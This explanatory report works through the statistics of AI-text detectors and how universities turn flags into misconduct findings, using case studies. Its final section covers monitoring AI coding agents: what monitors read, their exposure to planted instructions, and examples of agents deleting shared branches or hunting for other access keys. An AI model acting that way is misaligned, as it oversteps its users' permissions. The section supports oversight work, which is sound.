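An obvious way to check a flag is to run the essay through another detector. Out of 10,000 essays at 1% prevalence, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 99, so its precision is 48%. If a second detector has the same error rates and makes its errors independently, it flags 81 of those 90 AI essays but only one of the 99 human ones. Requiring both flags therefore raises precision to about 99%, but misses 19 AI essays instead of 10.

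If the second detector makes exactly the same errors as the first, its flag adds no information and precision stays at 48%. Even a small overlap in their errors lowers precision a lot. If the second detector repeats one in ten of the first one's false flags and still confirms 81 of the AI essays, precision is 89%, just below the 91% that the cost rule requires.

Using several detectors can also raise the false-positive rate if someone keeps trying them until one flags the essay. If seven independent detectors each have a 1% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one flags an honest essay is almost 7%.

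Detectors can share many of their errors. Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays in 2023. Liang (2025), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, reports that 18 were flagged by all seven and 89 by at least one. If the errors were independent, the chance that all seven flag an essay would be the product of their false-positive rates. For a given average, that product is largest when the rates are equal, so with the average of 61.2% it is at most 0.612⁷, or 3.2%. That is about three essays, compared with the 18 observed. By the same reasoning, the expected number of essays with no flags is at most about 0.1, and there were two.

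The detectors evidently tended to flag the same essays, probably because plain, predictable English misled all of them. A teacher who accused only the writers flagged by all seven detectors would still have wrongly accused one in five of these writers, even though a unanimous result might have seemed conclusive.

Visokay and colleagues found that two detectors made nearly independent errors on web pages. On 1.77 million pages with English text from before 2022, the open Pangram model flagged roughly 10% and Binoculars roughly 3%. Both flagged 5,278 of the pages (0.3%), close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent.

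The overlap in errors was probably low because page templates seem to trigger the Pangram model, while Binoculars reacts to predictable wording. Binoculars also did worst on short pages and the Pangram model on long ones, which reduces the overall overlap and may hide a correlation between their errors on pages of similar length. Student essays have no page templates, so a low overlap on web pages does not guarantee a low overlap on coursework.

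On the RAID benchmark, each of the two detectors caught about 72% of the English AI texts, and 58% were caught by both. At 1% prevalence, these rates and the false-positive rates on web pages imply that about 7% of the Pangram model's flags would be correct, compared with 20% of Binoculars' flags and 66% of the flags on which they agree. Requiring agreement is a large improvement for two mediocre detectors, but still not enough to support an accusation. It also misses most text that people write together with AI. On another benchmark, the Pangram model caught 94% of such texts, but only 34% were caught by both detectors.

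Two detectors from the same company can miss the same AI text without sharing false flags. The newer commercial detector Pangram 4 missed 36% of the RAID texts that the open Pangram model missed, but only 4% of those that the open model caught, so the two tend to miss the same texts. In a sample of older web pages, however, Pangram 4 cleared every page that the open model had falsely flagged. A university can measure how often two detectors share false flags by running both on essays from before ChatGPT and counting the essays that both flag.

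### Human reviewers

Many institutions rely on a person to check what a detector flags. People adjust to how common fakes are, but not necessarily enough. In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024) showed participants short silent videos of faces and told them after each one whether they had judged it correctly. When half of the videos were fake, participants caught 73% of the fakes and called 28% of the genuine videos fake. When only a fifth were fake, another group caught 55% of the fakes and called 16% of the genuine videos fake.

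The second group told real videos from fake ones about as well as the first, but was more reluctant to call a video fake. Psychologists have also found this low-prevalence effect in visual searches for rare targets. Some reluctance is sensible, because a rarer target calls for stronger evidence. Of the second group's "fake" verdicts, 46% were correct, whereas the first group's error rates would have given 39%. But the second group judged only 78% of the videos correctly, and someone who called every video real would have scored 80%. In practice, fakes are often much rarer than one in five, and reviewers might then miss an even larger share of them.

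Markers who do not expect AI text may miss nearly all of it. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for educators, describes a University of Reading test in which researchers slipped ChatGPT's exam answers into ordinary marking, and the markers almost never flagged them. The guide suggests that academics may be reluctant to report suspicions they cannot independently verify, so the markers may have suspected more answers than they flagged.

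The five admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' experiment knew they were looking for AI text, and they had an AUROC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. One of them rated nearly every essay "moderately likely human". When the officers leaned towards "AI", they agreed with GPTZero 68% of the time, which amounts to a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. If the probability that AI wrote an essay is 48% after a detector flags it, an independent opinion of this quality raises it to 66% if the essay looks AI-written and lowers it to 28% if it looks human. An independent second detector would change the probability much more.

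Even this may overestimate human reviewers. The officers judged a mixture of essays, while a reviewer checking flags sees only the texts the detector flagged. If the same bland style causes software to flag a text and people to suspect AI, the reviewer will tend to confirm the false flags. Some people are much better judges. Jabarian and Imas cite work by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer in which people who often used ChatGPT for writing detected AI text accurately, but consider expert reading too slow for large volumes.

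Asking several people has limited benefit because they share errors too. In Josephs and colleagues' experiment with equal numbers of real and fake videos, individuals were right about 73% of the time and the majority verdict on each video was right 84% of the time. If 15 people with the same individual accuracy made independent errors, their majority verdict would be right about 97% of the time. The majority in the experiment was less accurate than that, evidently because some videos fool most viewers.

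Whether a reviewer sees the detector's score first also matters. A reviewer who simply defers to the score adds no information, but the deepfake experiments suggest that people often disregard good advice instead. Josephs and colleagues cite a study by Groh and colleagues in which participants revised their answers only 24% of the time after seeing a model's prediction, and reversed them only 12% of the time. In another study they cite, by Boyd and colleagues, people working with a 90% accurate model were only 63% accurate themselves.

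Josephs and colleagues then gave participants a "model" that was always right. For some participants, it marked fakes by visibly distorting the faces. This persuaded people more often than a written verdict did, but these participants still recognised only 64% of the fakes.

These findings may not apply to a lecturer with a detector's report. Participants in Josephs and colleagues' test gave an answer before they saw the verdict, which may have made them stick to it, whereas a lecturer often opens an essay because of the score. The experiments also used videos, and participants faced no penalty for ignoring the advice. More persuasive alerts would presumably also make people more likely to accept a false flag, but Josephs and colleagues could not test this because their model never made mistakes. It is safest for reviewers to record their own opinion before they see the score, and to read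 some unflagged essays as well, so that a request for review does not reveal that an essay was flagged.

### Drafts, questioning, watermarks and signatures

In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review a few days after the award. According to Visokay and colleagues, a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of the story as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and the review was unfinished when Visokay and colleagues wrote. More detectors could check the same text, but drafts and notes would show how the author wrote it.

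Evidence of this kind is less likely to share a detector's errors, although it has errors of its own. A document's version history can show an essay growing over several days. But some honest students write offline or paste finished text from another program, and a dishonest student can retype a chatbot's essay by hand. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that 80% of honest students and 10% of AI users can produce a convincing history. If a student's flag has a 48% chance of being right, producing a convincing history lowers the probability of AI use to 10%. Failing to produce one raises it to 80%, which is still below 91%. Under these assumptions, having a convincing history is stronger evidence of innocence than lacking one is of guilt.

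Oral questioning has similar limits. A student who can explain why they chose an argument or a source probably did much of the work. One who cannot may be nervous, may have forgotten an essay from months ago, or may write English better than they speak it. AI users can also prepare by studying the essay they submitted. The questioner's opinion is more useful if they do not know the detector's score.

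A watermark is a hidden pattern that the developer of an AI model adds to its output. In one common design for text, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and makes the model favour one half. Someone who writes without the key picks from the favoured half about half the time. If those choices are independent, the chance of picking 130 or more favoured words in a 200-word passage is below 1 in 50,000, though repeated phrases can break that independence. This false-positive rate follows mainly from the design, so it does not depend on how predictable a person's English is.

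Even if only half of AI essays carried a detectable watermark, such a test would have a likelihood ratio of at least 25,000. At 1% prevalence, more than 99% of its flags would be correct. But it would miss every essay from a model without a watermark, and paraphrasing can remove the pattern. It can also correctly detect a watermark in an essay that a student wrote and used a model only to translate or polish, which could lead to a false accusation that AI wrote it.

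Signed provenance documents genuine material rather than detecting synthetic material. A camera or editing program attaches a record of a file's origin and edits, with a cryptographic signature that no longer matches if someone alters the file or the record. A valid signature is strong evidence that a particular device or program produced the file, unless someone has stolen the key. It does not prove that the scene was real, because a camera can sign a photograph of a fake image on a screen. A missing signature is very weak evidence that the file is synthetic while most cameras do not sign their pictures and many websites remove the record from uploaded files.

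## From a flag to a finding of academic misconduct

In August 2023, Vanderbilt University disabled the AI detector that Turnitin had added to its plagiarism software a few months earlier. Critics of detectors still repeat a calculation from the university's announcement, *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (Vanderbilt University, 2023). Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. At the 1% false-positive rate Turnitin claimed, the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them if it had been available then.

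The calculation assumes that people wrote all 75,000 papers. That was nearly true in 2022, because ChatGPT came out on 30 November, but it is not a safe assumption for any later year. Northern Illinois University applies the same method to 22.35 million essays by first-year students across the United States, stating the assumption that humans wrote them all, and gets 223,500 false flags. Vanderbilt also made its decision because Turnitin had given it less than a day's notice of the new feature and had not explained how the detector worked.

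The figure of 750 also doesn't show what share of flags are false, but Turnitin's own figures from the same summer allow a rough estimate. Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023) reports that the company had checked more than 65 million papers since April and flagged 10.3% of them as at least 20% AI-written. If its false-positive rate at that level was 1%, at most 650,000 of about 6.7 million flags were false. That would be a lot of papers to flag wrongly in a few months, but fewer than one in ten flags. Most of the flags were correct unless the real false-positive rate was above 5%.

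To get from false flags to the claim that universities who use detectors mostly accuse honest students, a critic needs four premises:

1. Detectors flag some genuine work.
2. Most student work is genuine.
3. A flag leads to an accusation.
4. The university has little other evidence.

Nobody seriously disputes the premise that detectors flag some genuine work. The rate varies from under 0.1% to several per cent or more, depending on the tool and the writer. Whether the other premises are true depends on the university, the course and the year.

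### How much student work is genuine

The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, surveys students about AI every year. In the latest edition, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), 94% of the 1,054 full-time undergraduates polled in December 2025 said they had used generative AI to help with assessed work. A defender of detectors can reasonably reply to Vanderbilt that a flag is likely to be right when nearly everyone uses AI.

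However, the 94% includes many uses that leave no AI text in an essay. The table shows some of the answers.

| Use of AI for assessed work | Have done it | Consider it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
| Generating text, then editing it before including it | 25% | 23% |
| Generating text and editing it with a digital tool | 17% | 22% |
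| Including AI-generated text directly | 12% | 15% |

The share of students who had included AI text directly rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026. Students could choose several answers, so the share who had done at least one of the last three things in the table is between 25% and 54%. The figures also cover any past use, so a student who once pasted in a paragraph counts towards the 12% even if the rest of their work is their own. The share of essays with AI text could therefore be much lower than the share of students who have used it.

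The survey had no question about whether the use was against the rules. Similar shares of students said that their institution encourages them to use AI (37%) and that it does not (36%). Stephenson and Armstrong expect that many students who use AI in assessments do so because their university encourages or requires it. The survey therefore shows that AI use is common, but not how common misconduct is. Even the 12% may include students who had permission, since slightly more students consider direct inclusion acceptable than have done it.

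Turnitin's figures have the same limitation. University of Technology Sydney's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) reports that the company found AI writing in over half of Australian assignments, and that 10% of these submissions were more than 80% AI-written. The article notes that a high score might reflect AI use that the student disclosed.

Permitted use can make a flag much weaker as evidence of misconduct. Suppose 500 of 1,000 essays contain AI text and the rules allowed it in 200 of them. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate flags 450 of the essays with AI text and five of the others. Of these 455 flagged essays, 99% contain AI text, but only 270, or 59%, contain AI text that the rules prohibited. If the university treated every flag as misconduct, it would wrongly accuse 185 students, including 180 who used AI with permission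 and whom a more accurate detector would still flag.

Prevalence also varies from term to term among a single lecturer's students. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, a blog post by a professor, describes running the detector Pangram on about 50 student responses from each of several terms. Pangram flagged none of 278 responses from before ChatGPT. The share it marked "AI" or "mixed" was 6% in each term of 2023, 26% in spring 2024, 18% in spring 2025, 42% in autumn 2025 and 6% in spring 2026. The last drop could mean fewer students used AI or more of them disguised it.

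A detector that made no errors on 278 test responses could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 1.1%. At that rate, about one flag in six would be false in spring 2026, but only one or two in a hundred the previous autumn. A flagged essay would look the same to the lecturer in either term.

A student who writes their own essays faces the same risk of a false flag however common AI use becomes. Some students worry about this. Being accused of cheating was the most common reason students gave Stephenson and Armstrong for being less likely to use AI, although the share who chose it fell from 53% to 42% in a year. One student reported avoiding certain words in essays in case they triggered a detector.

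### Mass referrals at Australian Catholic University

The premise that a flag leads to an accusation was largely true at Australian Catholic University (ACU) in 2024. In *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, an investigation for the Australian broadcaster ABC, Bergin (2025) cites internal documents that list nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct that year, about 90% of them related to AI. The deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called these figures "substantially overstated".

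One paramedic student told Bergin that Turnitin's report had marked 84% of an essay as AI-written. When the student asked for more evidence, the university sent another copy of the essay without the highlighting. ACU's integrity officers also asked students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice that Broadley said had since ended. A nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Meanwhile her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes is partly why she didn't get a graduate job.

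According to Broadley, ACU dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. Documents the ABC obtained suggest that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Both accounts could be true if lecturers referred students based on a score and investigators later dismissed those cases, but the students would already have been accused by then.

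Australian Catholic University's guidance was more careful than this practice. In *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, the university told lecturers to use Turnitin's AI indicator with caution and to submit supporting evidence. It stopped using the detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of problems, according to the documents.

The dismissal rate can differ from the share of accusations that were false, because investigators may dismiss a case they cannot prove or uphold one against an innocent student. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. If there were 6,000 referrals and 90% concerned AI, about 600 concerned something else. Broadley said that only about half of confirmed breaches involved AI. If the other half all came from those 600 referrals, ACU confirmed at most 1,200 breaches, although about 4,500 referrals were not dismissed. Either the internal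 figures are wrong, as Broadley says, or many AI referrals ended some other way, such as with a warning or a finding of a different breach.

Being investigated is a burden, even for students who are eventually cleared. University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a study in which 22 of the 771 students asked had been through some kind of misconduct investigation. The sample is very small, and students who had a bad experience may have been more willing to take part. Still, a university that treats an investigation as an easy way to check a flag should consider that it can mean months of withheld results for the student.

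### A score of 100% at Adelphi University

In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay he had written with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), the ruling in his later lawsuit, describes what happened. The professor gave the essay a zero, met Newby three days later and reported him the same day for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. The professor also wrote in the report that Newby denied AI had written the essay but said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant.

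Newby objected in writing. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, and both had given it a 0% chance of being AI-written. Such results mean little without knowing how often those tools miss AI text. On 3 December the university's academic integrity officer notified him that he was responsible for a violation and had to attend a plagiarism workshop.

The next day the professor wrote to Newby in an email that he had expected the integrity office to examine the file and make its own decision, but its system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they objected again. He advised Newby to tell the officer that AI had not written the essay. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later, stating that a group of faculty had reviewed the evidence.

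On 28 January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. Marber held that the professor's email had undermined the accusation, and that the officer had not considered the results from the other two detectors. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, although its code of conduct promised one, and had let one person decide both the case and the appeal.

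Marber made no finding about whether Turnitin was accurate or whether Newby had used AI, so the ruling is weaker evidence against detectors than it may appear. But it does show how an entire disciplinary process can go by without anyone weighing the detector's score. The professor thought the officer would judge the evidence, while the officer wrote in the notice that the professor had found Newby responsible.

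Adelphi argued that it had evidence besides the score. In court papers, Newsday reports, the university cited the essay's content and the professor's judgement, which drew on ten years of full-time teaching and thousands of papers. It also called Turnitin reliable and accurate. Newsday's earlier story on the lawsuit describes the essay as "deemed 'too advanced'" for a first-year student. Newby attributed its style to his disabilities and to the tutoring he received for them.

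The same polished style may have made the professor suspicious and triggered the software. If so, counting them as separate evidence would overstate the case against Newby.

### Cases at Michigan and Houston

A student at the University of Michigan makes a similar argument about disability in a lawsuit she filed in February 2026. The university had concluded that she used AI for course papers without permission, put her on disciplinary probation and required her to write a 1,000-word reflective essay. According to a law blog at Reason magazine, she alleges that people could mistake writing traits related to her anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders for signs of AI, and that the university violated disability law and her right to due process. Hoodline's *U-M 'Chatbot' Crackdown Backfires as Ann Arbor Student Sues to Save Diploma* (2026), a partly AI-written local news story, adds that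 instructors had accused her several times the previous autumn and that a "No Record" grade threatened her graduation.

On 28 July 2026, Judge Laurie Michelson ruled that the student could not sue under a pseudonym, but did not decide whether the student had used AI or whether the university had treated her fairly. The ruling makes a finding harder to challenge, because the student must now attach her name and her diagnoses to the accusation to contest it.

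A senior at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed against an F in autumn 2026. Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that the grade followed an accusation of submitting AI-generated work. Under the university's academic honesty form, the department chair decides a case and the dean's office hears any appeal. This avoids the flaw that Marber criticised at Adelphi, where the same officer made and reviewed the decision.

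An earlier case at the same university shows what evidence a student may have to produce. The Star's *A new headache for honest students* (2025) reports that Leigh Burrell received a zero on an assignment worth 15% of her grade because her professor suspected that AI had written it. DevX's *Students recording homework sessions to counter AI accusations* reports that she sent the English department chair 15 pages of time-stamped screenshots and notes, and got the grade back. Some students now record their screens for hours while they work. An honest student without such a record may have a much harder time contesting an accusation.

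These cases became public because students contested the accusations, and those who know they are innocent are presumably more likely to do that. The cases show how a false or poorly supported accusation can happen, but not how often it does.

### When courts have upheld findings

Universities often have better evidence than a detector score. In summer 2026 the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest court for education disputes, decided three cases about AI. Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* reports that the evidence was faulty references rather than detector scores. The court overturned one finding of fraud and upheld two.

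A marketing student in Groningen submitted a thesis whose bibliography contained errors made by AI. He admitted at once that he had asked ChatGPT to reorganise the list, and he produced an earlier version without the errors. The examination board still found fraud, because the main text cited three sources that were missing from the bibliography, and the board believed AI had invented them. The judge searched for them online and quickly found a suitable source for each. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) notes that this search was unusual, because the judge normally checks mainly whether the university followed its rules. The court suggested that the right response to the errors was a lower mark rather than a punishment.

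A master's student in Rotterdam lost her case. Her programme allowed AI only if students declared what they had asked it and what they had used. She filed no declaration for one assignment and an incomplete one for another, and she had let ChatGPT compile both bibliographies, which included invented references. The court considered a bibliography a full part of the submitted work. Her use of AI was not in dispute, so no detector could have strengthened or weakened the case, which depended on the programme's rule.

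In the third case, a law student in Maastricht denied using AI at all. She blamed errors in years, titles and page numbers on haste, a poor internet connection and incomplete notes, and also mentioned her dyslexia. She submitted the notes, but the judge could not find the errors in them. The court had no conclusive proof, but it considered fraud the best explanation and upheld the finding.

Courts elsewhere have also accepted this kind of evidence. *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* (Ali, 2026) reports that a Dubai court upheld a student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis with fabricated references.

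A fabricated reference can be much stronger evidence than a lecturer's impression of the style. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of students who break the AI rules leave an invented source in their essay, compared with 1% of those who do not. An invented source then has a likelihood ratio of 30. If a flag has a 48% chance of being right, finding an invented source in the flagged essay raises that to about 96%. Someone should first ask how the error got there, because, as the Groningen case shows, a student can also introduce false references by using AI for something minor.

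A detector's flag can also start an inquiry that ends in a finding. An AI detector flagged the writing of Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College. (He may be the Schnell who wrote *Who Wrote This?*) In September 2026 the college's president asked a faculty-led committee to review his use of AI in his academic publications and public writing (Dartmouth, *An Update on the Provost Review*, 2026). *Dartmouth provost resigns after AI detector flags his writing* (Williams, 2026) reports that the committee found he had used AI to alter his writing meaningfully and had not been forthcoming about it. He resigned in October. The work in question included a newspaper column about AI cheating (ABC News, *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing*, 2026).

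### The prosecutor's fallacy

A disciplinary panel member commits the prosecutor's fallacy if they conclude that a flagged student has only a 1% chance of being innocent because the detector wrongly flags only 1% of honest essays. This is another case of reversing a conditional probability. The name comes from criminal trials, where a prosecutor may tell a jury that only one innocent person in a million would match a DNA sample and conclude that the defendant is almost certainly guilty. But in a country of 60 million, about 60 innocent people would match.

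The opposite mistake is sometimes called the defence attorney's fallacy. A student at a university like Vanderbilt might argue that the detector wrongly flags hundreds of papers a year, so theirs could be one of them and the flag proves nothing. Suppose AI wrote 10% of 75,000 papers. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would make 675 false flags but also 6,750 correct ones. A flag would then raise the probability that AI wrote the student's paper from 10% to 91%, which makes it evidence of AI use, though not proof.

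The right prior also depends on how the essay was selected for checking. If a university screens every submission, the prevalence among all submissions is a sensible prior. If a lecturer checks only essays that already seem suspicious, the prior should be higher, provided that the lecturer's suspicions are usually informative. But the lecturer cannot then present the same suspicion to a panel as additional evidence, because the prior already accounts for it.

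### How certain a university should be

Collins (2026), in *Moral Lessons From the Demoralized*, complains that a recent article about professors acting as judges of AI cheating never asked what their evidence was worth. The worth of such evidence depends partly on how much certainty a finding requires. Many American universities use the "preponderance of the evidence" standard, which requires misconduct to be more likely than not. Adelphi's code of conduct uses this standard, as does the University at Buffalo. The Dutch Council of State requires proof "beyond reasonable doubt".

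Read literally, "more likely than not" means a probability above 50%. Minimizing the expected harm from wrong decisions gives the same threshold only if a false finding and a missed cheat are equally bad. If a false finding is ten times as bad, the threshold is 91%. "Beyond reasonable doubt" has no agreed numerical value, so the last column of the table below uses 99% as an example of a very strict standard. The table shows how common prohibited AI use must be before a flag alone meets each threshold. It assumes 90% sensitivity and, for simplicity, that all AI text is prohibited.

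| False-positive rate | Prevalence needed for 50% | For 91% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 36% | 85% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 10% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |

With a false-positive rate of 1%, a flag alone meets the "more likely than not" standard once prevalence exceeds 1.1%. A university that punished students on that basis would be applying its standard correctly, even though almost half of them could be innocent. That might be tolerable if the sanction is a workshop, as it was for Newby, but hardly if it is expulsion.

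Some universities avoid this result by requiring a second kind of evidence. The University at Buffalo says it requires "additional evidence" of unauthorised AI use to meet its preponderance standard, as quoted in the ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. The university had accused one student of cheating on three assignments, based on Turnitin's findings. She showed that she had not cheated, then started a petition against the software.

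A rule that a score is never enough allows for errors that a probability calculation leaves out. A university seldom has a reliable estimate of prevalence, of its detector's false-positive rate on its own students' work, or of how much AI use was permitted. A calculated probability of 91% could be badly wrong for any of these reasons. Without this uncertainty, the rule would look arbitrary, since a very accurate detector could be more convincing than a weak score and a weak witness together.

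Even under the stricter Dutch standard, a student can lose without conclusive evidence. The court accepted that there was none against the Maastricht student, but she lost because her explanation did not fit her own notes. Erasmus Magazine suggests that the standard may explain why few AI cases have reached the courts. If so, protecting innocent students also means that some who broke the rules go unpunished.

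### Whether classmates' AI use counts against a student

Bayes' theorem requires a prior, and the obvious one is the prevalence of AI use among students like the one accused. How a panel interprets a student's essay therefore depends partly on what other students do. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, and the professor's Pangram results are used as estimates of prevalence. A flag would be right about 98% of the time in autumn 2025, when 42% of responses were flagged, and about 85% of the time in spring 2026, when 6% were. If a finding required a probability of 91%, the same flagged essay could lead to one in autumn but not in spring.

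In an example used by legal philosophers, a thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 499 paid for a ticket. If the organisers sue one spectator at random, it is more likely than not (50.1%) that this person did not pay. Yet most people would refuse to find the spectator liable. Similarly, if 60% of a class had cheated on an assignment, few would accept that a university could punish any student in the class without reading their essay.

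One explanation is that the statistic has no connection to what this spectator did and would be the same if they had paid. A flag, by contrast, depends on the student's own text and probably would not have occurred if they had written the essay themselves. Another objection is that if a panel could convict students because their classmates cheat, honest students could not protect themselves and would have less reason to stay honest.

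There is also no single correct group for estimating prevalence. A student belongs to a university, a course, a year and a nationality, and AI use may differ in each. Some of these groups would plainly be unfair to use. Northern Illinois University, citing a report by the charity Common Sense Media, says that teachers are more likely to accuse black students of AI plagiarism. A university that estimated prevalence from its past accusations could therefore end up treating past bias as evidence against new students.

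However, a panel can't avoid a prior by refusing to discuss it. Someone who treats a flag from a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate as near certainty has in effect assumed that about half of students use AI. Where AI use is rare, a more accurate prior protects the accused. In a supervised exam where perhaps one student in a thousand could use a chatbot, a flag from this detector has only about an 8% chance of being right, and a student's lawyer would want the panel to know that. It would be odd to let only the university present evidence about prevalence.

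An early case in Texas shows how suspicion can spread across a class. In 2023 several news articles reported that a professor had failed seniors in an agriculture class over suspected use of ChatGPT. Texas A&M University-Commerce responded that no one had failed, but that some students had a temporary grade of "incomplete" while the professor investigated. It had already cleared several students, and one had admitted using ChatGPT. That admission might justify looking more closely at the class, but it would have been weak grounds for punishing any other student.

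A reasonable compromise is to use prevalence for decisions about the whole pool, such as whether to screen essays at all and what a flag should lead to, and to require evidence about the individual for a finding. Panels could also start every case from the same low prior. With a prior of 5%, a flag from the detector above would raise the probability of AI use to 83%, and further evidence with a likelihood ratio of a little over two would raise it to 91%. This would treat students equally across courses and years, but it would let off some students who cheated in courses where AI use is widespread, and it would be too harsh where cheating is much rarer than 5%.

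### What universities and regulators allowed in late 2026

Several universities, including ACU, have followed Vanderbilt in abandoning detectors. The consultancy CAQA reports in *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm* that Curtin University in Australia announced it would turn off Turnitin's AI detection from 1 January 2026 but keep the plagiarism check. Goldbach (2026) reports in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that Indiana University's Kelley School of Business does not approve detectors for use because it considers them "highly unreliable". Goldbach recommends that universities assess drafts instead, and runs a company that sells software for doing so.

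Other institutions keep detectors but limit what staff may conclude from them. The University of Kansas's *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* calls the result "information, not an indictment". The University of Southern Mississippi tells staff that a misconduct decision cannot rest on a score alone, and that Turnitin did not design the tool for texts under 300 words or over 30,000. These limits exclude many discussion posts and most doctoral theses. A teaching guide, Idaho Pressbooks' *AI Detection and Accountability*, permits detectors as a starting point for a conversation but never as sole evidence. Turnitin itself tells customers not to use its detector as the sole basis for action against a student.

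Such limits are only useful if staff follow them. The University of Melbourne also keeps Turnitin's detector and says it does not treat the result as definitive proof. Yet UMSU, the university's student union, describes a hearing at which a student was asked only why the writing might have come up as AI-generated. Someone at the hearing then acknowledged how unreliable the technology was, and the university dropped the allegation a week later. A panel that relies on the student to explain a score is using the score as its main evidence, whatever the university's policy is.

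Do argues that the burden of proof should stay with the university, and that any institution using a detector should publish the false-positive rate it assumes and compare that rate with the number of submissions it screens. This would be better than quoting a vendor's figure, and more useful still if universities also published how many flags led to referrals, how many of those referrals they dismissed, and why. Without that information it is hard to judge a system, as in the case of ACU, whose numbers are contradictory.

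Regulators have so far said more about evidence and assessment than about detection software. CAQA advises against confusing indicators with proof, and cites Britain's Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews student complaints, in support. England's regulator, the Office for Students, and the charity Advance HE published research in November 2026 that drew on 244 staff and 91 students. According to Goldbach, it found that many unsupervised assessments are easy to complete with AI and that students can often use AI in ways nobody can reliably detect. A university that lowered its detector's threshold to catch more of this use would also flag more honest students.

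## Monitoring AI agents: how many alerts are real

A company that monitors its AI agents may be looking for a much rarer target than a university is, among far more items. One company's coding agents can produce tens of millions of trajectories in a few months. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's work on one task, including its steps, tool calls (such as commands, file edits and web requests) and, where available, written reasoning. Monitors search these records for misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against the intent of the people the agent works for.

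Monitors differ in how much they read. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reads everything the agent read and did, including its reasoning. The monitor in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the developers remove the agent's prose because it could cause the monitor to judge a dangerous action safe, and the tools' output because an attacker may have planted instructions in it.

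The developers tuned this monitor mainly to catch overeager agents and honest mistakes. In one case based on Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching the computer for other access keys. Whether flagging such an action is correct depends on what the user would have agreed to, which the trajectory may not show.

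### Who pays for a false alarm

Some monitors check each action before it runs and can block it, so a false alarm disrupts the user's work. In Claude Code, a blocked agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task, so a false block usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user has to step in. Other monitors read trajectories afterwards and send alerts to a reviewer, so a false alarm takes up the reviewer's time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers both kinds of monitor for the company's internal use of its models.

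False alarms can also make people miss the next true alert, because reviewers who expect alerts to be wrong may stop looking. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that people simply bypass a noisy tool. When they built OpenAI's automated code reviewer, they therefore accepted that it would find somewhat fewer bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. They weigh the value of showing a finding to a programmer as

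p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

where p is the probability that the finding is correct, S the harm that a correct finding prevents, V the cost of checking it and F the damage from a false alarm. The value is positive when

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

This is the rule for accusing a student, with a term added for the effort of checking. For a misconduct charge, F is large. For an alert about an agent's finished work, F can be close to zero because nobody is being accused, and the condition becomes p > V / S. Even a very unreliable alert can be worth checking if the possible harm is serious enough.

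### Ten misaligned trajectories in ten million

Suppose a company's agents produce 10 million trajectories, ten of which are misaligned. A monitor that catches all ten and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises ten true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alert in 1,000 is real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be one in a million. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 3 million harmless trajectories without a false alert.

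If a reviewer needs ten minutes per alert, checking them all takes about 1,670 hours, roughly one person's working year, or 167 hours for each misaligned trajectory found. The work is worthwhile if the average case involves an agent that could delete a production database, but not if it involves one that skipped a minor test. A company might therefore be spending its money well by reviewing agents' work at a precision of 0.1%, although a university could not defend bringing misconduct charges at that precision.

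A second, more careful monitor can do much of this checking. If it clears 99% of the false alerts and keeps nine of the ten true ones, about 109 alerts remain, which take 18 hours to read. This estimate assumes the second monitor does not share the first one's errors.

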